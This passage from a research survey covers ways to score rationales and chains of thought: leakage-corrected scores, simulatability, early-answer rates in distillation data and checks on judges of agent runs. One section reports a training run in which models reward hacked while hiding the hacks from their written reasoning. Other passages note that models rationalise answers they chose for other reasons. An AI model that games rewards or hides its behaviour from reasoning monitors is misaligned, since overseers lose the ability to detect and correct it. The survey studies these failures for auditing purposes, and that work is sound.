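RORA ranks the four language models in the same order as the workers did, but so do RQ and the version without safeguards, so the ranking can't show that correcting for leakage helped. For single rationales, RORA's correlation with the ratings is 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV (0.37 and 0.03 when comparing ranks). A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings. This moderate agreement is enough for comparing large sets of rationales but not for judging a single one. Jiang and colleagues report single-rationale correlations only for RORA and REV. The version without safeguards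 would have been a better comparison, since REV does unusually badly on StrategyQA.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people can reward leakage too. When Hase and colleagues collected general quality ratings from crowdworkers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether a T5 model could tell the answer from the rationale alone. LAS had no clear relation to the ratings. Workers in the RORA study were explicitly told to discount restatement, which makes their ratings a better test of RORA but also brings them close to RORA's definition of quality.

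### Questions with changing options

The right answer in a multiple-choice test might be "refrigerator" for one question and "Rio de Janeiro" for the next. No fixed list of words gives the answers away, so fastText on its own is of little use. For CommonsenseQA, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a small recurrent network that encodes the question and the options separately and picks the option whose vector matches best.

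| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, human-written | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| ECQA plus answer | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
| CoS-E, human-written | 0.398 | 0.128 | 0.198 | 0.235 |
| vacuous | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| answer only | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.432 |

With five options, the maximum is about 1.61. RORA again separates the human rationales in ECQA from the bare answer, while the bare answer gets the highest LAS score. REV also does well here, as its design would suggest. Jiang and colleagues object that REV's evaluator doesn't receive the original question. As a result, a rationale that only repeats the question can get a very high REV score (0.436 in their experiment).

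CoS-E's human rationales score barely higher than vacuous ones, and the dataset has well-known quality problems. Hase and colleagues report that about a fifth of the explanations in version 1.11 come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions.

There is some reason to doubt ECQA's score of 1.30. In one printed example, which asks about a town known for disco, the human rationale says that Rio de Janeiro fits and that the other options don't, as in "Hotel is not the town known for disco." Someone who knew nothing about the options could find the answer by elimination. To detect this, a probe has to connect each "not" with the right option, which a weak model does poorly. If many ECQA rationales have this form, part of their high score may be leakage that the first step missed.

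### Settings and the central assumption

Two settings, the detection threshold and $\lambda$, control how strictly RORA treats leakage. Jiang and colleagues varied both on StrategyQA, with DeBERTa as the evaluator. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the score of vacuous rationales to about zero. Facts with the answer attached had scored higher than the facts alone at 0.1, but scored slightly lower at 0.01. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 20 also removed the advantage of attaching the answer. When $\lambda$ was above 100, the evaluator started to ignore the legitimate evidence too, and all the scores fell towards zero. RORA ranked the four language models correctly over a wide range of both settings.

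Anyone applying the method to new data can repeat this check by making artificial rationales in the same way. If the bare answer scores well above zero, the settings are too lenient. If the genuine rationales also drop to zero, either the settings are too strict or the rationales don't explain anything.

No setting can repair the assumption that whatever a small model can use is leakage. It can fail in both directions.

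- **Evidence that looks like a leak.** If a question asks whether a person could have met someone, the word "died" in the rationale may be the decisive fact. It will also predict "no" across the dataset, so fastText may flag it. The T5 model may then write it out of some versions, and the evaluator will learn to discount it.
- **Leaks that look like evidence.** A rationale could identify the answer by elimination, by a roundabout description or by a combination of words that means nothing separately. A weak probe will overlook these, and a stronger evaluator can still use them.

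A more capable probe would find more leaks, but it would also flag more explanations that predict the answer by giving legitimate evidence. This matters more here than in other audits because a good explanation is supposed to predict the answer, and only the probe's weakness makes it possible to distinguish evidence from leakage.

RORA doesn't test whether a rationale is true, either. One printed example is a rationale for the claim that the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers' and White Sox's baseball stadiums. It gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, which is much less than both the wall's real length and the distance from Los Angeles to Chicago, and it mentions the Yankees for no reason. The crowdworkers were told to ignore such errors. A high score also doesn't mean that the rationale describes how a model reached its answer, since a model can write a persuasive case for an answer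 it chose for other reasons.

REV has the same two limits. Chen and colleagues used it to score chains of thought from two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. The average score was 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA 59%. Each model's reasoning supported whatever answer it gave, so right and wrong answers came with similar scores.

### Should a bare answer score high or low?

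RORA gives a bare answer almost nothing. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, start from the opposite requirement. They want to test scores of consistency, which measure whether a rationale fits the answer that a model gave, and nothing can fit an answer better than the answer itself. FRAME has three requirements:

1. The model's own predicted answer, used as a rationale, gets the highest score.
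2. Rewording that rationale leaves the score roughly the same, and changing its meaning lowers it.
3. The score for that rationale doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

None of the scores they tested met all three. On e-SNLI, they gave two simulators the predicted answer as the rationale and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain was 9.1 points for a LAS-style simulator with ordinary pretraining and 54.8 points for one that started from random weights. The rationale gave the answer away completely in both cases, but the pretrained simulator had less to gain because it could already predict most of the answers from the question. The pretrained simulator's gain also differed by 33 points between items the original model got right and items it got wrong, compared with about two points for the simulator that started from random weights.

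Chan and colleagues recommend simulators without pretraining, which did much better on the first and third requirements but less well on the second. To test the idea on people, they had five annotators answer 50 CoS-E questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The cipher kept the annotators from using what they already knew. Seeing the predicted answer raised their accuracy by 71.6 points with the cipher and by 51.6 points in plain English.

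The experiments show that RQ and LAS reflect the simulator's prior knowledge as much as the rationale. The same is true, to some extent, of any measure that subtracts a baseline. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale can be perfectly consistent and still reveal very little about anyone's reasoning, and they conclude that the field should move beyond such scores.

Whether a bare answer, with no reasoning, should score well depends on the purpose of the score. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) checks that the label at the end of a model's reasoning matches its reported prediction. A bare answer would pass, but this is harmless because the study uses the check only to catch contradictions. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025)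 favors passages from a medical report that are enough on their own to reproduce the prediction. That makes sense for passages selected by a doctor. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that it makes less sense for free-text rationales, which often rely on the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable explanation only for someone who knows the question.

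### Newer scores

The RORA experiments used language models from 2023 and earlier, so the scores of particular models are little guide to current ones. The older approach to scoring is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a simulator on explanations much as Hase and colleagues did. Other papers ask a large language model for a rating. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to judge, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether a rationale adds knowledge beyond the claim it explains. This is much less work than RORA, but fluent explanations can sway such judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations made 14 judge models an average of 12.5 to 13.8 points worse at rejecting wrong answers.

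In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with replacing the trained simulator with a prompted language model. Their simulator had to predict a text classifier's outputs after seeing explanations of how the classifier works. The researchers chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that simply solved the task correctly would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only the class names, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any explanations. Adding explanations then improved their scores little.

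An earlier remedy was to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that said only that Class_0 means "surgeon". It outscored every real method of the same type. They recommend including a leaking baseline like this in any such comparison and drawing more test items from the classifier's errors. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

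Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the leak by changing what the observer has to predict. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and has to guess how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. Restating the answer can't help, because the predictor has it in both cases. Their score, the **normalized simulatability gain** (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

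$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, NSG is $0.08/0.30\approx27\%$.

The 7,000 pairs of questions came from a set of moral dilemmas and from tables of real cases, such as patients or employees, where the two cases in a pair differ in at most two features. The explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had an NSG of between 11% and 37%, averaged over five predictors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped the predictors less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that an outside observer would lack.

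For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it swerved into the men. A score that measured only whether the first explanation supported the first answer would have missed this inconsistency.

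NSG also depends on how predictable the model is without its explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more in line with its stated rules, and a predictor's accuracy without the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. If the rules brought accuracy to 85% both before and after training, NSG would fall from 44% to 30%, even though the model had become easier to predict and predictions made with the rules were just as accurate. It is therefore best to report both accuracies beside the score.

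The predictors are also language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which uses a similar test, leaves open how closely their predictions match people's. NSG also requires the explainer to answer further questions. A language model can easily do this, but the crowdworkers who wrote the e-SNLI and ECQA explanations years ago can't. An auditor of existing rationales therefore still needs a score such as RORA, with bare answers and vacuous rationales as controls.

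## Testing whether a chain of thought derives its answer or restates it

RORA trains an evaluator to ignore words that give away the answer. This suits short rationales, which can support an answer without stating it. But a chain of thought is supposed to reach the answer, so a correct one reveals it by the last line. A model that reads the whole chain can therefore score close to 100% whether the reasoning is sound or empty.

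In one chain of thought for 17 × 24, the model calculates that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them to get 408. In another, it starts with "The answer is 408" and then writes that 340 and 68 add up to that. Both chains are correct and contain nearly the same words and numbers, but they differ in where the answer first appears and whether the text before it is enough to work it out.

An auditor can examine this with three checks, starting with the cheapest.

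1. Delete every sentence that declares the answer, such as "therefore the answer is C", and give the rest to a reader model along with the question. If the reader does no better than with the question alone, the chain offered it nothing except the answer.
2. Find the first mention of the answer and record its position as a fraction of the chain's length.
3. Cut the chain off at increasing depths and record how often a weak reader model answers correctly from each piece.

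Unlike a small-model probe, a reader model receives the question and can use prior knowledge to answer it. Its baseline is therefore its score without the chain of thought, which can be far above chance.

The first two checks need a way to recognise the answer in running text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) searches mathematical chains for four patterns. Of the matches, 46.8% were the answer in the box the prompt asked for, 27.2% followed the word "therefore", and 15.3% followed a phrase such as "the answer is". The other 10.7% were just the number, as in "plus 1 makes 8281", which a filter for stock phrases would miss. On 100 hand-labelled sentences, 92% of the detector's flags were right, but it found only 74% of the real answer statements.

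Searching for the bare number causes the opposite error. If the answer is 12 and the problem mentions 12 apples, the search will match the apple count in the first line instead of the answer. It helps to read a sample of the matches before relying on their positions.

### Why a shuffled chain still helps

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) shows why success by a model that ignores word order is not a safe sign of a leak in chains of thought, though it was a sign of one in earlier audits. One model wrote a chain for each question, and a reader then answered the question with the chain in its context, either intact or scrambled. The table gives the reader's accuracy in per cent for one of eight writer-reader pairings, all from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. MATH-Hard consists of difficult mathematics problems without answer options.

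| What the reader saw besides the question | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| the chain's words in random order | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| three-word blocks in random order | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| five-word blocks in random order | 81.3 | 65.7 |
| whole sentences in random order | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| the intact chain | 84.2 | 72.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, the intact chain adds 34.3 points, and the same words in random order still add 19.7, or 57% of the benefit. Keeping three-word blocks together raises that to 83%. Order matters more in mathematics, where shuffled words keep 41% of the benefit, presumably because the answer depends on which number is subtracted from which.

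Most of this benefit doesn't come from copying a stated answer. Wang and Wei removed the sentences that declare the answer, which make up 3–11% of the words, depending on the dataset. Accuracy didn't change detectably on MMLU-Pro or on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and it fell by about half a point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. When they cut more and more text from the end of each chain, accuracy fell steadily. If the whole benefit had come from the last few lines, accuracy would have dropped sharply once they were cut.

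They also tested subtler cues. Deleting the words that a chain shares with the correct option did little harm. Replacing those words with words from a wrong option did more harm, but the reader then chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so relevant vocabulary alone doesn't explain the effect.

Words can be legitimate evidence for an answer even when their order is ignored. For example, a chain of thought that mentions high aldosterone, low renin and low potassium will point a reader who knows medicine towards one diagnosis. An auditor who treated all predictability from unordered words as leakage would reject this chain along with the empty ones.

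However, the controls don't show that the chains *derived* their answers. A chain written to justify a known answer would mention the same three findings. It might also spend more words on the right option than on the others, and a reader could notice that emphasis even in shuffled text. So a high score on shuffled words is consistent with both sound reasoning and rationalisation. A fairer test compares the suspect chains with chains for the same questions that are known to have been written without the answer, since only the amount by which the suspect chains score higher would be suspicious.

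The strength of the reader also matters. This one answers half of MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions correctly on its own, and it can infer an answer from a few technical terms. A word-counting classifier has no such knowledge, so it would be more worrying if it did equally well on the same shuffled text. The result also applies only to reading a finished chain. The model that wrote the chain may well have needed to produce the steps to find the answer.

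### Correct chains that make bad training data

Position is more informative than vocabulary when the chains will serve as training data. Developers often train a model on chains of thought that it or another model has written, a practice known as distillation, and keep only the chains that end in the correct answer. If the model can't solve a problem, they commonly show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. These answer-conditioned chains all pass the correctness filter.

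In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured the harm from training a model on chains of thought written with the answer in view. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of chains for 935 mathematics problems: blind chains, for which it saw only the problem, and answer-conditioned chains, for which it also saw the answer and was asked to reach it. They kept only chains that ended in the correct answer, then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

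On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on blind chains scored 95.1%, nearly matching the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 78.9%. These are averages over three training runs. The second copy's accuracy didn't drop on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it dropped about 20 points on the two hardest and 27.2 points on problems from AIME, a harder competition. Answer-conditioned chains are usually shorter, but that doesn't explain the drop, because a copy trained on blind chains cut to the same lengths scored 95.0%.

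A simple text search reveals the difference between the two sets. The **early-answer rate** of a set of chains $C$ is the share in which the correct answer first appears within the first fifth of the reasoning:

$$\mathrm{EAR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf 1[\mathrm{pos}(c)<0.2]$$

Here $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ is the position of the first mention, from 0 at the start of the chain to 1 at the end. The rate was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% for the blind ones.

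More than a quarter of the blind chains also appear to leak the answer early, although the model that wrote them had never seen it. A model can solve an easy problem in a few lines and spend the rest of the chain checking. Some matches will also be coincidences. Whether an answer appears early depends heavily on the problem. When the answer-conditioned chain had an early answer, the blind chain for the same problem had one 48.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the other problems.

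This limits what we can infer from the check about a single chain. In a pool with equal numbers of answer-conditioned and blind chains, about 36% of the chains with early answers would be blind. Flagging only chains where the answer appears within the first 5% of the reasoning would reduce that share to about 24%, since this happens in 41.9% of answer-conditioned chains and 13.3% of blind chains. The rate of early answers is most useful for comparing two sets of chains on the same problems.

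To see which chains lowered accuracy, Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned chains into 438 with an early answer and 497 without, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. As a control, they trained two more copies on the blind chains for the same two groups of problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in one training run.

| Training chains | 438 problems with an early answer | The other 497 problems |
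|---|---|---|
| Blind | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2 | 86.2 |
| Loss | 29.8 | 8.6 |

The losses differ by 21.2 points, but Lee and colleagues give 16.9 as their main result, which includes two more training runs. Over the three runs, the copy trained on late-answer chains beat the copy trained on early-answer chains by 22.0, 13.2 and 18.0 points, or 17.7 on average. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference between the two blind copies leaves 16.9. On either figure, the early-answer chains do most of the harm, but the late-answer chains also do some, so a filter that drops early answers only partly fixes the problem.

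The top row of the table shows that nearly half of the blind chains in the first column also mention the answer early. The copy trained on them still scored 94.0%, so an early answer is evidently not harmful by itself. But when Lee and colleagues deleted the one line that first states the answer from each of the 438 answer-conditioned chains, typically 1.4% of the text, the retrained copy scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points.

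A likely explanation is that blind chains state the answer early when a short calculation has produced it, while answer-conditioned chains can copy it from the prompt. A model trained on answer-conditioned chains would then learn to state an answer before computing it. This fits its results on new problems, where it mentioned its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the copy trained on blind chains, and gave no answer on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4%.

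Deleting answer statements therefore had very different effects in the two studies. It barely affected Wang and Wei's reader, because the rest of the chain was enough to identify the answer. In the other study, where a model learned to write such chains, one badly placed line made a large difference, so a chain can pass the stripping test and still be poor training data.

Lee and colleagues also kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. When the prompt asked the model to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end, the trained copy scored 90.7%, and the early-answer rate was 36.0%, about midway between the other two sets. With two neutral instructions, the scores were 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore lowers the score by only about a point, and most of the drop comes from the request to argue towards it.

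Developers can also use the check before training to estimate how much accuracy a model will lose. Across eight models, the rise in the early-answer rate when the answer was visible had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy later lost. For one model from a family outside the original sample, Lee and colleagues predicted a loss of 17.4 points and observed 17.6. For another, they predicted 24.4 and observed 29.8. The sample of eight is small, and it excludes a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its trained copies broke down and scored under 5%. But even a rough forecast is useful, since the check needs only a few hundred chains and a text search.

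Training on answer-conditioned chains did no detectable harm on multiple-choice tests. The blind and answer-conditioned copies scored 37.6% and 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 54.8% and 54.0% on part of MMLU. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little derivation choosing an option requires. However, all of these copies had learned from mathematical chains, so the result doesn't show that answer-conditioned chains written *for* multiple-choice questions are safe to train on. In programming, where the model has to produce a solution, answer-conditioned training again reduced accuracy, from 68.3% to 58.8% on the MBPP+ benchmark, although every program in the training data had passed its tests.

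### Transfer utility

Feeding a weak reader progressively longer prefixes of a chain shows how useful information builds up before the answer is first mentioned. Roytburg and colleagues turned this into a score, **transfer utility**, and applied it to 84,396 chains from 12 openly available reasoning models. The questions came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (a law-school entrance exam). The readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). Each reader received the question and the first part of a correct chain, and could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering.

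Let $f^{(W)}_p(x)$ be the accuracy of reader $W$ on problem $p$ after the first $x$% of the chain. Averaging over the problems $P_x$ with a value at that depth, and then over the set of readers $\mathcal S$, gives a curve for each model $T$ that wrote chains:

$$\mu_T(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{W\in\mathcal S}\frac{1}{|P_x|}\sum_{p\in P_x}f^{(W)}_p(x)$$

Transfer utility is the average height of this curve over the set of depths $X$, which runs from 2% to 100% in steps of two:

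$$\mathrm{TU}(T)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu_T(x)$$

Suppose we measure at four depths. Chains that explain each step might take the reader's accuracy from 20% to 40%, 70% and 95%, which gives a transfer utility of 0.56. Chains that leave the important steps until the end might give 20%, 20%, 20% and 95%, for a score of 0.39. Chains that open with the answer would give 95% at every depth and score 0.95. Used alone, transfer utility therefore gives the highest score to the chains an auditor wants to catch.

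Roytburg and colleagues have two defences against this. The first is a second score, based on the depth at which the reader first gets each problem right. If $h(x)$ is the share of problems for which that happens at depth $x$, then for each reader the score is

$$\frac{-\sum_{x\in X}h(x)\log h(x)}{\log|X|}$$

and the final figure is the average over readers. It is 0 if the reader always succeeds at the same depth, as it would if every chain opened with the answer, and 1 if the successes spread evenly over the whole length.

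The second is an answer-free version of transfer utility, which discards every prefix in which a detector finds the answer. The table shows six of the 12 models. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 12.

| Model | Accuracy over all tasks (%) | Overall transfer rank | MATH, all prefixes (rank) | MATH, answer-free (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 0.347 (11) | 0.299 (12) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 0.600 (1) | 0.431 (6) |
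| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 0.549 (3) | 0.507 (3) |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 0.342 (12) | 0.346 (10) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 0.577 (2) | 0.580 (1) |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 0.528 (4) | 0.554 (2) |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks second to last on transfer. Its chains are short and seldom repetitive, and they probably leave out steps that a weak reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues overstate the pattern when they conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest. GPT-OSS-20B, the second most accurate at 76%, ranks ninth, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third on transfer. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is modest, at −0.39. The narrow interval around it (−0.42 to −0.36) comes from resampling chains rather than models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for another dozen models.

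Length is a more serious complication because longer chains tend to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68). Across all three tasks, the ranking after adjusting for length still agrees fairly well with the original (0.73). On MATH alone, the agreement is only 0.41, which could be chance with 12 models. The score there may partly measure how much the model writes.

The answer-free control mostly preserves the model ranking, which correlates with the original at 0.87 on MATH, 0.92 on the LSAT and 0.61 on GPQA. The top-ranked model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, drops the most, from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Much of its apparent helpfulness therefore came from prefixes that already contained the answer. GPT-OSS-120B stays near the bottom on MATH and GPQA.

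Removing prefixes that contain the answer should make the reader's task harder, yet the last two rows of the table show both scores rising. This is probably because the control also changes which chains the average includes. At late depths, most of the remaining chains are ones where the detector hasn't yet found an answer, and it misses some answers. It found none in 16% of the correct MATH chains, so those chains stay in at full length. A simpler alternative is to use only the first half of every chain. The answer appears that early in 10–16% of chains, depending on the task, and the resulting rankings correlate with the original ones at 0.85 to 0.96.

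### Copying the answer or continuing the argument

Transfer utility lets the reader continue reasoning after the cut, so a success may come from the prefix or from the reader's own work. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by requiring the reader to answer immediately in one condition and letting it continue the reasoning first in the other. The study split chains from three stronger models into ten pieces of similar length and gave four weaker models the first piece, then the first two, and so on.

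They then compared the first prefix that led the reader to a correct answer with the first prefix that stated the answer. The table gives the percentage of first successes that came before the full answer appeared, counting only cases where the original model was right and the reader succeeded at least once. A ZebraLogic answer is a whole grid showing, for example, who lives in which house and owns which phone.

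| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader must answer immediately | 5.5 | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| Reader may continue reasoning | 88.1 | – | 77.1 |

On AIME, readers that had to answer immediately were mostly copying. In 94.5% of cases, they first answered correctly when the answer was already in the text. All four readers also improved at nearly the same points, as expected if the result depended on the chain rather than the reader. When readers could reason before answering, they usually succeeded earlier in the chain. The same chain can therefore look like a bare answer or a helpful argument, depending on whether the reader is allowed to reason.

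Results on MMLU-Pro differ because the readers can answer many of the questions without the chain. Their scores differed before they had seen any of it, and their ranking stayed roughly the same for much of its length. A correct answer from a reader before the chain states the answer is therefore weak evidence on MMLU-Pro that the chain helped.

Checking only for the complete answer is too crude for ZebraLogic, because a chain can reveal most of the grid without ever stating all of it in one place. Cheng and colleagues instead had a language model count the cells that each prefix stated correctly. On average, 82.8% of the cells had appeared by the readers' first success when they had to answer immediately, compared with 37.7% when they could continue. Any answer with several parts, such as a list or a table, needs a similar partial count.

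For the AIME figures, the search accepts the correct integer anywhere in the chain, so a coincidental match puts the leak too early and makes more successes look like copying. In the other condition, the 88.1% may include problems the reader could have solved alone, since the four readers solve between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems without help. Each longer prefix also gives the reader another chance to be right by luck.

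In a further analysis, Cheng and colleagues accounted for the reader's own ability by keeping only cases in which the reader failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that stopped before the answer appeared. Of 494 such prefixes, 235 mainly supplied an approach, such as a way to set up the equations, and 234 supplied concrete intermediate results. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. These cases are the study's best evidence that a partial chain can do more than reveal its answer.

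Readers can also help locate the answer in a chain of thought when there is no answer key. If four readers that must answer immediately all give the same answer, the prefix may already state it. On AIME, the prefix stated the agreed answer in 67% of first agreements, and in 92% when the agreement had to persist over two consecutive prefixes. Because the readers may agree on a wrong answer, their agreement marks where the chain settles on an answer rather than where it becomes correct.

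### What the chain leaves out

All of these checks read text, so they can't find anything the model didn't write. Results from a small training run at Google show how much they can miss when a model reward hacks, meaning that it earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,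 which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

A perfect reader of these chains could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. A cruder check, counting suspicious words, would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. Google had to look at the solutions as well as the reasoning to notice the problem.

The early-answer rate can fail in the same way. When Lee and colleagues instructed the writer to derive first and state the answer last, early answers became less common, but training on those chains still lowered performance by about four points. A developer who selected or rewarded chains for a low early-answer rate could end up with rationalisations that just state the answer later. For training data, recording the prompt behind every chain is safer, because the prompt shows directly whether the writer had seen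 the answer.

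## Checking judges and monitors of model reasoning against simple text baselines

Developers also use tools to assess what a model did. A language-model judge may read the record of a run and report where it went wrong, and an activation probe may flag flattery or harmful requests. Researchers test these tools on labelled examples, which can leak their labels like any other dataset. If a word-count classifier or a rule about position does as well as the tool, a high score on that test set is no evidence that the tool relies on more than such surface features.

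### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

When an AI agent fails a task that takes many steps, the developer can't tell from the failure alone which step to fix. In failure attribution, a judge reads the run and names the faulty step or agent. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) checked three benchmarks for this task. The errors in Who&When Pro are injected by giving an agent an extra instruction at one step and then letting the run continue. AFTraj mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. Aegis contains conversations among several agents, and the judge must name the ones at fault.

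Finding an error should require comparing steps. In one run, ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, concludes that it has found a book and can now put it in place, although the previous step shows that the drawer was empty.

Xu and Gao built a classifier that can't make this comparison. It combines TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word weights, and a word weighs more if it is frequent in that text and less if it is common across all texts. The logistic regression learns how strongly each word counts for or against a label. The classifier scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score.

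The classifier found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 57.2%. Without the agent's written reasoning, the classifier's score dropped to 21.2%, so most of the cue is in what the agent wrote at the faulty step. Stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" explain little of the result, because a classifier trained without them still scored 98.4%. The largest weights went to ordinary words such as "already", "can" and "keeps". On smolagents, the only other agent system in the benchmark that records its reasoning, the same method found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs.

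ALFAgent has a second cue that can be used without reading the text of the steps. The steps after the injected error contain no written reasoning, a side effect of how the designers resumed the run. A rule that picks the last step with written reasoning as the error is right in 310 of the 311 runs. In the benchmark's video runs, always picking the final step scored 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

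### Moving the cue but not the error

These results show that cues exist, not that the judges use them. To test this, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every empty step after the error. The reasoning then ran to the last step, step 30, while the error stayed where it was. Let $f$ be the judge, $c(X)$ the step that the cue points to in run $X$, and $\tau$ the edit. The **follow rate** is how often the judge's answer moves with the cue:

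$$\Pr\big[f(\tau(X))=c(\tau(X))\,\big|\,f(X)=c(X),\ c(\tau(X))\neq c(X)\big]$$

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had given 361 correct answers at the step where the reasoning originally stopped. Neither judge moved any of these answers to step 30, and their overall accuracy fell by only 4.2 and 9.0 points, respectively. The judges evidently weren't using the cue, which also explains why they could score so far below a rule that ignores the text.

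Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on labeled ALFAgent runs, twice each, and all four copies scored at least 99.7% on held-out runs. After the edit, the two 1.5-billion-parameter copies lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the two eight-billion-parameter copies lost 35.7 and 30.9. Before fine-tuning, the extra text had lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's score by only 4.5 points. A developer who compared judges on the original runs would have chosen a fine-tuned one, which scored about 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, but that judge would have failed on runs where the agent kept writing after its mistake.

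The follow rate alone would not have shown this, because at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30, and most of the new wrong answers fell on other steps after the error. The test should therefore also record the loss of accuracy.

Wording is harder to test because it can't be moved to another step. Xu and Gao had the faulty step paraphrased instead, which changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by less than two points. Without retraining, the word classifier still found the error in 273 of 285 paraphrased runs. The paraphrases weakened the cue but didn't remove it, so the test provides little evidence about whether the judges use it.

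### Ties that depend on the mix and the metric

On AFTraj, a judge reads a run turn by turn and must flag the first faulty turn. A TF-IDF classifier that sees only the current turn and GPT-4.1, which sees all the turns so far, each got 82 of 163 failures right, but both were right on only 36. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | All | 55 natural failures | 108 injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
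| Activation probe on Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| TF-IDF, current turn only | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |

The word classifier leads by 17.6 points on injected errors and trails by 34.5 on natural ones. If $q$ is the share of injected errors, the two methods tie when

$$17.6\,q=34.5\,(1-q)$$

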